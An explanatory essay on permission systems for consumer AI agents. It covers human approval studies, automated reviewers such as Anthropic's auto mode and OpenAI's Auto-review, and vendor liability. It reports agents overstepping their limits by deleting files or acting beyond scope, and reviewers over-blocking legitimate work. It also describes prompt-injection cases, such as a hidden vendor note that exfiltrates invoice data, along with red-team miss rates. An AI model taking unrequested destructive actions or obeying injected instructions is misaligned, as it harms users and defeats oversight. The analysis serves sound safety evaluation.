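Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while Anthropic's testers read commands, and wording can affect people's decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests, half of which were bad. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests, while those who saw the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the consequence of the action approved 24.2%. But players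 of the browser game caught about two thirds of the threats from commands alone, so reading commands doesn't by itself explain a catch rate as low as 14% among people who understand them. Nobody has repeated Yan's test with raw commands, but non-experts would probably do much worse on that version.

Bad actions were common in Yan's test and in the game, but each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. This difference fits all three results, because somebody who has just seen two strange requests will probably look harder at the next. However, none of these studies varied only the share of bad actions, which Hossain and colleagues say future studies should do.

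Session length is the only explanation that has been tested directly, and it accounts for little of the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17%.

**Attention.** Yan's participants may have paid more attention than Anthropic's testers. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and had just asked them about purchases and private messages they hadn't asked the assistant to touch. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work, which the prompts interrupted. This explanation is also untested, and it is hard to separate from rarity because attention and rarity vary together across these studies.

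Rarity and attention seem the most likely main causes. In both respects, people who use an agent at home are more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants, because nearly everything the agent proposes is fine and they are focused on getting a task done, such as booking a trip. Plain wording should help them, but 60% is probably too optimistic for everyday use.

### Giving people more to look at

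An obvious improvement is to show people what led up to the request. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent save full rows of invoice data in a file called `report.csv` and ask permission to email it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully will allow the email.

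The interface quotes the user's original restriction and lists raw invoice rows as the source of the attachment. Users can check this against a record that the agent can't alter. In the experiment, though, most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. People who got the same facts as a chronological list approved 32.5% of the bad requests, compared with 24.2% for people who used the interface, and that difference could be due to chance.

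People also had more to read, so the median decision took 33 seconds with the new interface, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt. They refused more of the legitimate requests too, 14.2% compared with 8.3%. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each action. At 33 seconds each, approving the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would have taken about ten minutes, and most people would probably rather do some of the tasks themselves.

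Many agents let users inspect an action trace, a record of the steps the agent took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether traces help people find mistakes. They ran three studies of Microsoft's web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants watched the agent work on tasks such as finding out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed the guess, which appeared in the trace among many other details.

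The researchers then tried shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised only 39% of wrong answers, often saying that the process had looked reasonable. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people recognised 65%, although the two displays were tested on different tasks.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace. When people found an error, they took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% with the ordinary trace, but that difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6, possibly because the checklist's green ticks reassured them.

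These participants were checking whether an answer was right, which is different from deciding whether to allow an action. They were also experienced with agents and had several minutes for each task, so non-expert users with less time are unlikely to do better. People are also poor at noticing when an agent has been turned against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the attack, and technical experts often did worse than others.

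#### Approving the result instead

Users can also review changes after the agent has made them but before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that works this way:

1. The agent runs its commands without a prompt for each one. It sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
2. If the agent tries to read something sensitive, such as a stored key, YoloFS stops and asks, because nobody can undo a leak.
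3. After each command, the agent gets a list of what actually changed and can go back to an earlier state.
4. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and keeps or discards the changes. The agent can't make that decision itself.

In tests of YoloFS on tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes were still pending the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and succeeded as often as ordinary agents.

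For the cluttered desktop, the user would get one question at the end, with a list of changes that included the deleted "temp" folder and everything in it. The photos would still exist at that point, but the user might well skim a list of 200 changed files and approve every change. YoloFS is also a Linux command-line program, so non-experts could benefit only if a vendor built the same idea into its product. It covers only files, and an email can't be held for review once it has been sent.

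### The case for keeping people in the loop

The poor results might suggest that vendors should stop asking users altogether. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue against this. They agree that current approval is "broken" and that it turns users into "OK-button machines". But they think that some human participation is necessary, for five reasons:

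1. A model that checks actions against the user's request relies on that request, and most requests are imprecise.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't work it out.
3. An attacker who can fool the agent with hidden instructions may be able to fool the model that guards it.
4. A user who states a rule directly, such as which folder an agent may read, leaves less room for error than a model that has to guess what they want.
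5. All 21 production agent systems they examined, meaning ones already in real use, rely on users in some way, through approval, rules or limits on scope. None relied on a model alone to work out what the user intended.

The second reason is the strongest. The folder name "temp" doesn't show whether the owner still wants any photos kept there. The agent could open the folder and make a better guess, but only the owner knows whether the 212 pictures are holiday rejects or the only copies. Even a more capable model would therefore have to ask or leave the folder alone.

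The fifth reason is out of date, because the industry is no longer settled on human approval as the main check on individual actions. Wang and colleagues collected their data in April 2026. Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code users that August, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Users can still set limits, and Claude can still ask them for permission.

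The fourth reason applies much better to rules than to approval prompts. A rule that limits an agent to one folder works even if the user stops paying attention later. Approving an action reflects what the user wants only if they read the prompt, and the 910 testers who approved a dangerous command presumably didn't want it to run. But even a rule can leave an action undecided, as it did for most of Yan's participants, who chose "ask".

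The third reason is a real concern, but it doesn't show that people are safer judges. Attackers can fool people too, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. Wang and colleagues write that human participation provides a "reliability floor" that models can't match. That is hard to accept for approval of individual commands, because people in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer bad commands than the classifier did.

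Wang and colleagues reject the claim that better models will soon make people unnecessary, because greater capability does not supply missing information. They also respond to the objection that human approval can't keep up with the number of actions, arguing that designers should improve the approval process as they did with browser security warnings. Users widely ignored early versions of those warnings, but followed them much more after researchers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

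The comparison with browser warnings supports asking less often at least as much as it supports asking better questions. Wang and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions run without a prompt and asking about ambiguities before the task begins. For a non-expert user, that could mean one question before the agent changes anything on the desktop, such as "Is there anything in 'temp' that you want to keep?", with the photos shown beside it. The user can answer this without understanding a command. If they don't answer, the agent can leave the folder where it is.

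## Safety settings chosen by the vendor

The vendor's choices mostly determine whether an agent asks about the "temp" folder and whether it leaves the folder alone when nobody answers. Users who never open the settings get the vendor's defaults.

### Defaults, enforced limits and recommendations

A default applies unless the user changes it. An enforced limit is a restriction that the user cannot switch off, or can lift only case by case. A recommendation has no effect until the user acts on it. A good default protects non-experts who leave the settings alone, but they can lose that protection by picking the wrong item in a menu, whereas an enforced limit stays in place after such a mistake.

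| Setting | Class | How a user gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review | Default | Choose another mode from a menu |
| Cowork's prompt before permanent deletion | Enforced limit | Click "Allow" |
| Auto mode's block on sending private data out | Enforced limit, but only inside auto mode | Leave auto mode, or replace the rule in a settings file |
| Claude in Chrome's ban on purchases | Enforced limit | Anthropic offers no way |
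| "Skip all approvals" | An option that removes the default | Choose it from the same menu |
| Advice to approve by hand when mistakes would be hard to undo | Recommendation | Ignore it |

Cowork's deletion prompt is probably the most useful of these for a non-expert. Anthropic promises that Claude asks before permanently deleting files "in any mode", including "Skip all approvals". The user doesn't have to find a setting, and the question is about files, which people understand better than commands. But if a session still keeps its folder permissions permanently, as it did when Michael and Roesner tried Cowork, a user who lets Claude delete one duplicate may not be asked before it deletes anything else in the folder.

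Claude Code has a much narrower version. According to Anthropic, it handles `rm` commands specially when they target critical places such as the home folder or the whole disk. In auto mode in a terminal, it asks the user for approval and refuses the command if they don't answer within two minutes, which is the right default for someone who is away. The check now covers whole home or profile folders, which were involved in two of the August losses, but not a folder like "temp", and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands.

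Users can get around auto mode's block on data transfers. Anthropic designed the mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request, but the user can switch modes with a click or two and try again. Anthropic also explains that users who write their own list of unconditional rules lose this one if they leave out the marker that stands for the built-in rules, though few non-experts will edit that list.

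Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions among the things Claude may not do "regardless of permissions". The list also includes completing instructions from emails or web content, which is what a prompt injection tries to make Claude do. The user can't lift this ban, but Anthropic can't guarantee that Claude will follow it. Codex's block on internet access is firmer because the operating system enforces it.

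Enforced limits are rare, at least among coding agents. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the MiniScope team) looked for ten kinds of mechanism in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases. Users had to turn on 109 of them, 64 were on by default but could be turned off, and 32 were on and could not be turned off. Half of those 32 only record what the agent did. The 109 include 26 modes that skip approval, which should be off by default, so that figure makes the industry look slightly worse than it is.

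### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic has documented auto mode mostly for Claude Code. If someone made the cluttered desktop its working folder and asked it to delete temporary files, Anthropic's description suggests the following course:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has written, such as one that always blocks a certain command. It sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program.
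2. Claude lists the Desktop. Reading files, and editing them inside the working folder, normally needs no review. Most other actions, including shell commands that change something and calls to outside tools, go to auto mode's classifier.
3. Claude proposes `rm -r ~/Desktop/temp`. The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's earlier actions apart from simple lookups, and any standing instructions. It does not receive Claude's own explanations or the results of earlier commands.
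4. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, the classifier looks again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the classifier allows the command, it runs and the user sees no prompt. If the classifier blocks it, Claude gets the reason, usually the name of a rule, and looks for a safer way or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts. Once the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. If the classifier gives no verdict at all, the command doesn't run.

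Separately, Anthropic's scan for hidden instructions adds a warning to suspicious content before Claude reads it.

The third step involves a trade-off. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that the agent can't improperly influence the classifier's decision, and withholds results so that an attacker's text never reaches it. When engineers tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. But without the directory listing, the classifier has only a request to delete temporary files and a command to delete a folder named "temp", so it can't determine what the folder contains.

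The written rules also leave it unclear whether the classifier would block the deletion. One rule blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, while another allows file operations in the working folder. A user can override the first rule by naming the exact action, but "delete temporary files" doesn't name the folder.

Users can tighten the review with instructions in plain language. If they write "don't delete anything", the classifier should block deletions until they say otherwise, whatever Claude concludes. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and may drop that instruction. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends writing a rule, which few non-experts could do. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This suits a programmer with a long job, but it is a poor fit for a case like "temp",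 where only the owner knows the answer.

In Cowork, the outcome also depends on the permission for each connector tool, as Anthropic sets out:

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | "Skip all approvals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the review flags it | Runs |
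| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

The names "Needs approval" and "Always allow" are both misleading in auto mode. "Always allow" removes the automated review as well as the prompt, so a user who chose it months ago to stop an interruption now has less protection than one who never changed the setting.

### From an option to the default

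Auto mode began as an opt-in preview for Team subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions made it the default on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users. The new default reaches more people because Anthropic has been merging Cowork into the ordinary Claude app since 16 September.

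Anthropic gave organisations more time before changing their default. The Claude apps still start in Manual for most Enterprise users, and Anthropic has promised to email administrators before changing that. Claude Code also starts in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Letting administrators review a change like this is reasonable, but it meant that people without an administrator got the change first, although those who had already chosen Manual kept that setting.

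OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox. The sandbox stays in place (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three.

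Codex leaves far fewer decisions to a model's judgement than Claude Code, where every shell command the classifier approves runs with the user's own access unless the user has also set up the sandbox. Michael and Roesner found that Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, was off by default in early summer, so users at that time got the sandbox automatically but had to turn on the reviewer themselves.

OpenAI applies stricter settings to its own staff. The configuration it has published for internal use turns on Auto-review and permits only the two restricted sandbox modes, so employees cannot choose "Full access". Home users can, because the sandbox is only a default for them.

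Google's coding agents have comparable switches, but less is known about how they work in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, a terminal agent with a mode that skips approval and a setting that marks a project as untrusted. With that setting on, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials, which is safe but not very useful. Google's Antigravity and Jules are closed-source, and the researchers couldn't establish more than half of what they looked for across closed-source products as a group.

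### What the vendors measured

Besides running an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic had a model grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to data use. The model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

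Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure how often an ordinary session goes wrong. The comparison also wasn't an experiment. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had different work or better habits. The system may also have flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, which would lower the share with serious harm even if auto mode prevented nothing. But the gap held at every level of severity and points the same way as the experiment, so auto mode probably does help, though the size of the benefit is much less certain.

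Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The results on unseen attacks are more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them.

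An earlier test produced worse results and is probably closer to everyday use. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier, then running on an older model, let through 17% of them, or about nine. Its first pass alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions as dangerous. Adding the second pass cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic admits that for someone who carefully reads every prompt, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

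Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and it ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% with all checks off.

That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because almost all the protection came from the models' own resistance. Even with their checks off, the Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

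Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes the claims about prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program that then steals the user's data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent that.

OpenAI's own figures are in a similar range. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run code or steal data. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data lowers the second figure to 90.2%, though they considered most of the extra misses not very serious. They also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

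The best outside evidence that automated review beats no review comes from Zhu and colleagues. They planted attacks in the materials of coding projects and gave the projects to six agents, all running the same model. When the agents skipped approval, 95.6% of the attacks' intended effects occurred. When a small separate model reviewed each permission request, the figure fell to 29.2%. That rate is still high, but the reviewer was an ordinary model that no vendor had tuned for the job.

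### When nobody has said what is allowed

The evidence looks much worse for the vendors in a November 2026 paper by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks on a shared system or clearing out old files. Each job had an answer key that defined what the agent could touch, but the request often omitted that limit. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approves.

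While the agents worked, the reviewers approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. On these numbers, the researchers found no significant sign that the reviewers could distinguish the two kinds of action. They then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again:

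| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | The same with the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | The same with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The paper reports three miss rates for Claude Code on the original requests, 54%, 42% and 67%, all for the same 24 actions. The classifier approved 13 of them during the jobs, 10 when the researchers resubmitted them for a comparison with a stronger model, and 16 in the baseline round for the test of the added sentence. The differences show that the classifier's verdicts vary from run to run, and 24 actions are too few for a precise rate. The 54% describes what happened in use, while the 67% is the figure to compare with the 8% measured with the added sentence. The abstract says this improvement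 was measured on 132 actions, but the percentages match the counts for all 143 out-of-scope actions in the study.

The results differ from Anthropic's mainly because the bad actions were different. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, and Apollo's attacks were malicious by design. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary commands aimed at the wrong thing. Of their 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. The reviewers could not have known about these rules, so the high miss rates reflect missing information more than poor judgement. The jobs' designers deliberately left the requests vague. Anthropic's 17% is the closest comparison, since those actions were also overreach without an attacker, and the classifier failed for much the same reason.

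A more capable model did not fix the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell to one in 24, but only because the model refused to answer the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, this setup blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

Home users' requests are more like these vague jobs than like Apollo's attacks. The user's desktop holds nobody else's files, but many unstated rules apply there, such as "not the photos". Stating the scope takes no technical skill, and it also improved the actions the agents proposed. When the three agents repeated all 128 jobs with the added sentence stating the scope, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

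The study's sentences all came from the answer key, so they were complete, and partial or mistaken ones weren't tested. A person tidying a desktop may not think of the photos until they are gone. An agent could propose the sentence, such as "I'll delete only files ending in .tmp and leave every folder alone", and let the user correct it. Auto mode works against this by discouraging clarifying questions.

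Even a clearly stated limit didn't always hold. In one run with the added sentences, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of them. For these approvals, it usually gave the reason that the damage would be small or reversible. A vendor could fix this with a firmer rule about what happens when authorisation is missing.

### Evidence from programmers, protection for everyone

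Nearly all of this evidence concerns coding. Anthropic says that its August data apply specifically to Claude Code and that it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. That is plausible, but none of those figures measures how often auto mode stops an agent from emailing the wrong person or cancelling the wrong booking. Yan's simulated day covered such errands but included only seven unwanted actions.

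Auto mode's default rules reflect its origins in software development. Many of the actions they block, such as overwriting a shared code history or releasing software to customers, will never come up when somebody plans a holiday. The rules against destroying older files and against sending private details to people the user didn't name should also work well for everyday tasks like this.

One assumption behind auto mode may not hold for Cowork. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files in the project folder without review partly because programmers can check the changes through version control, but a folder of Word documents usually has no such history. If Cowork treats edits the same way, an edit that garbles a document could get past both the automated review and the deletion prompt.

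### How defaults wear away

Before August, Claude Code asked for permission by default, yet a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which removes nearly as much protection.

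OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues mention that a sizeable minority allowed every command that began with `python`. One person's settings always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no checks.

People who can write a settings rule can use one to remove a protection. Non-experts need a simpler method to do so, and Cowork provides one by putting "Skip all approvals" in the same menu as the safer modes. In Chrome's Cowork side panel, the chosen mode carries over to future sessions, so a user who picks "Skip" once out of impatience can permanently remove the automated review. OpenClaw once had a similar weakness, when its error message named the setting that would lift the block. If "Skip" expired at the end of each task, people who really want it would need only one extra click to turn it back on.

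Vendors can also turn an enforced limit into a default that users can change. Claude Code used to prompt before deleting a home folder even when the user had bypassed every other check. Since version 2.1.311, Anthropic has let users turn that prompt off by setting a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The variable is meant for disposable machines, and nobody will set it by accident.

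Auto mode is partly an attempt to stop this erosion. It lets people who would otherwise bypass the checks avoid most prompts and keep some protection, and it ignores their broadest rules while it is on. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A fall in the share of bypassed sessions would show that auto mode has worked more widely, but the published figure for that share dates from before auto mode became the default.

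### One policy for everyone, or one for each user

Auto mode's built-in rules are what Michael and Roesner call a product-level policy, because every user starts with the same rules. Michael and Roesner argue that agents should support user-level policies, which reflect what a particular person wants. They give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would hinder someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

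They reviewed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions and found three recurring aims:

- **Little work for the user.** Twelve systems let people write rules in ordinary language or predicted the rules for them.
- **Precise rules.** Eleven expressed permissions in a formal language, which leaves less room for interpretation.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve relied on ordinary program code or on the user's own decision, and didn't leave enforcement to a model.

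No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, which matters to someone who clicked the wrong button.

The five commercial agents in the review (Claude, Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT's agent mode) did better on changing permissions, but they tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a model decide in a way the user could barely see or influence. For example, Codex users could turn Auto-review on or off for a session but not for individual tools.

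A user-level policy protects people only as well as the choices they make, which is a weakness for those who can't configure anything. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach of the three groups. A product-level policy requires nothing from the user, and the vendor can correct it for everybody at once. But one set of rules has to suit tasks as different as planning a holiday and managing accounts, and will sometimes be wrong for both.

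Vendors should probably set a common minimum of protection and make it easy for users to add stricter rules. The minimum would cover actions that hardly anyone wants an agent to take unasked, such as permanently deleting old files or paying a stranger. Users should have to make a separate decision each time they go below it. A system that predicts permissions from past behaviour could then do only limited damage when its predictions are wrong.

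When Michael and Roesner saw Claude act without asking under "Needs approval", the only sure way to prevent it was to give up the tool. Anthropic has since begun rolling out "Always ask", which applies to a single tool in every mode. Users can now set their own limits without writing code, for example by applying "Always ask" to the tool that sends email. However, Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool, and a later click on "Always allow" cancels the setting. Anthropic also says only that Claude "is built to ask", which is weaker than saying that the tool cannot run without approval.

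### What strict settings cost

An obvious objection to all enforced limits is that they make agents less useful, and that people who can't get their work done will look for a way around them. Zhu and colleagues measured this by turning mechanisms on and off in their six coding agents. They counted how many of each task's requirements the agent met and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred. The changes are in percentage points:

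| Limit | Change in attack success | Change in requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No network access, or only approved addresses | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Only listed commands allowed | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Listed dangerous commands blocked | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Only permitted folders | −48.1 | +0.3 |

Blunt limits do make an agent less useful. Almost all the requirements that agents could no longer meet without network access were ones that needed it, and an agent that can't write anything can't finish most jobs. Narrower limits interfered very little with the work, and sometimes improved it by blocking an attack that would have spoiled it. Restricting which folders the agent can use worked about as well as any other limit, and non-experts understand it best.

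The researchers gave every task a legitimate way to finish, which real work won't always have, and ran all the agents on one model, GLM-5.2.

Vendors also profit when agents stop less often, because people then give agents longer jobs and use more of what the vendor sells. Anthropic advertises that auto mode users at companies submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because keen users adopted it first. OpenAI promotes Auto-review by claiming that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often. Given this incentive, a vendor's word is not enough to show that the more profitable setting is also the safer one.

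The vendor's and the user's interests seem to coincide on routine command approvals, since people catch so few bad commands. They conflict when a pause would help the user, as it would before deleting "temp". Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept Cowork's deletion prompt in every mode, even though the prompt delays unattended work, and it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the classifier. But it also steered Claude away from asking clarifying questions and accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

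## Who is responsible when an agent does damage

When an agent deletes a user's files, the user bears the loss unless a contract or a law shifts it to someone else. Vendors usually don't have to pay for the lost files. If they did, they would have a stronger reason to make an agent pause before a risky deletion.

When an agent does damage, people often confuse who caused the harm, who could most easily have prevented it, and who must pay for it. Suppose a user gives an agent permission to edit a folder of family photos and asks it to remove the duplicates, but it deletes several hundred originals.

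Identifying the cause does little to establish who is responsible for the deleted photos. The user connected the folder and made the request, the vendor built the agent and chose its defaults, and the model picked the wrong files. If any one of these had not happened, the photos would still exist. The model acted last, but blaming it doesn't help the user because it has no money to compensate them.

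The vendor was mostly responsible for preventing the damage, because it could have made the agent move files to the Trash instead of deleting them. The user could also have copied the folder first, which takes a few minutes, but a non-expert may not think to do it. Who must pay for the loss depends on the contract and on where the user lives, so a user in Germany and a user in Texas who lost photos to the same fault could have very different claims.

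### What the vendors' terms say

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible" for everything Claude does on their behalf. The clause covers messages, purchases, data that Claude reads or changes, scheduled tasks and computer use. Users must also respect other websites' terms, including any limits on automated access, though few people will know which sites have such limits.

This is partly reasonable. If an agent orders a television, the shop needs to know who owes the money, and the account holder is the only plausible person. But the clause doesn't separate what users owe to outsiders from what they and Anthropic owe each other. When Claude deletes the user's own photos, no outsider is involved, so "you remain responsible" just means the user bears the loss.

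The clause also fits badly with Anthropic's own admission that users can't realistically check every command or watch scheduled tasks.

Other vendors get a similar result from their general terms. In early 2025, OpenAI's standard terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the past twelve months' fees. Google's US terms used the same formula, with $200 in place of $100. Under either cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

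OpenClaw's code comes with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software, offers no warranty and excludes all liability for its authors. That seems fair to volunteers who charge nothing, but it leaves the user with nobody to claim compensation from.

Terms like these bind users only as far as the law allows.

### The case for making the vendor pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known argument for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to agents, it goes roughly like this:

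1. Accidents cost something and so do precautions, and a good rule keeps the total low.
2. A party that has to pay for an accident will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.
3. So the party with the cheapest precautions should pay.
4. For most damage by consumer agents, that party is the vendor.

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a vendor with 10 million users spends $1 million on making its agent move deleted files to the Trash, and this spares one user in 10,000 a $2,000 loss each year. That prevents 1,000 losses, totaling $2 million, in the first year. If each user instead spent half an hour learning to prevent the same deletions, it would take them five million hours in total. These figures are invented, but the vendor can prevent the losses with less total effort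 because it has to do the work only once.

The fourth step is the weakest, since it depends on the precaution:

| Precaution | Who can take it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and safe defaults | The vendor | It builds them once for everybody |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The vendor | Users can't retrain the model |
| Knowing which files matter | The user | Nobody else has the information |
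| Choosing a narrow folder | The user, if the vendor asks clearly | The user knows what the task needs |
| Keeping a copy the agent can't reach | Either | Users can sync their files, and the vendor can store earlier versions |

The argument still holds even though users know things the vendor doesn't, because the vendor can learn much of this by asking before the agent deletes anything. But it seems fair to hold users responsible for what only they know, provided that the vendor asked in words they could understand.

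Making vendors pay for damage seems unlikely to make users careless with family photos, which money can't bring back. A better objection is that a vendor that pays for every loss will raise its prices or remove useful features, so careful users will pay for careless ones. It could make sense for people who turn off protections to bear more of the loss themselves. But Cowork lists "Skip all approvals" beside its safer modes, so someone who chooses it may not have understood the risk.

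The argument is weakest for free software. OpenClaw's developers could turn its sandbox on by default with far less effort than millions of users would need to do it one by one. Yet if volunteers had to pay for every installation that went wrong, probably nobody would publish software like this. The developers may still have a moral duty to choose the safer default, even if making them pay would be a mistake.

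### A lost folder under the EU's new rules

European law has moved some way towards making vendors pay. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers compensate people for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was careful.

Suppose the family photos disappear in a country that has adopted the new rules, and that the rules cover this agent. The user's claim would go through these steps:

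1. **Product.** Software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Cowork's move to Anthropic's servers therefore makes no difference.
2. **Manufacturer.** The claim is against the company that developed the agent or put its own brand on it.
3. **Damage.** Deleted data counts if the user didn't use it for professional purposes. Compensation includes the cost of recovering it.
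4. **Defect.** The agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presented it, how people would foreseeably use it, and the needs of its intended users.
5. **Proof.** The user has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely.
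6. **Defences.** The court may reduce the payment if the user was partly at fault. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit what it owes.

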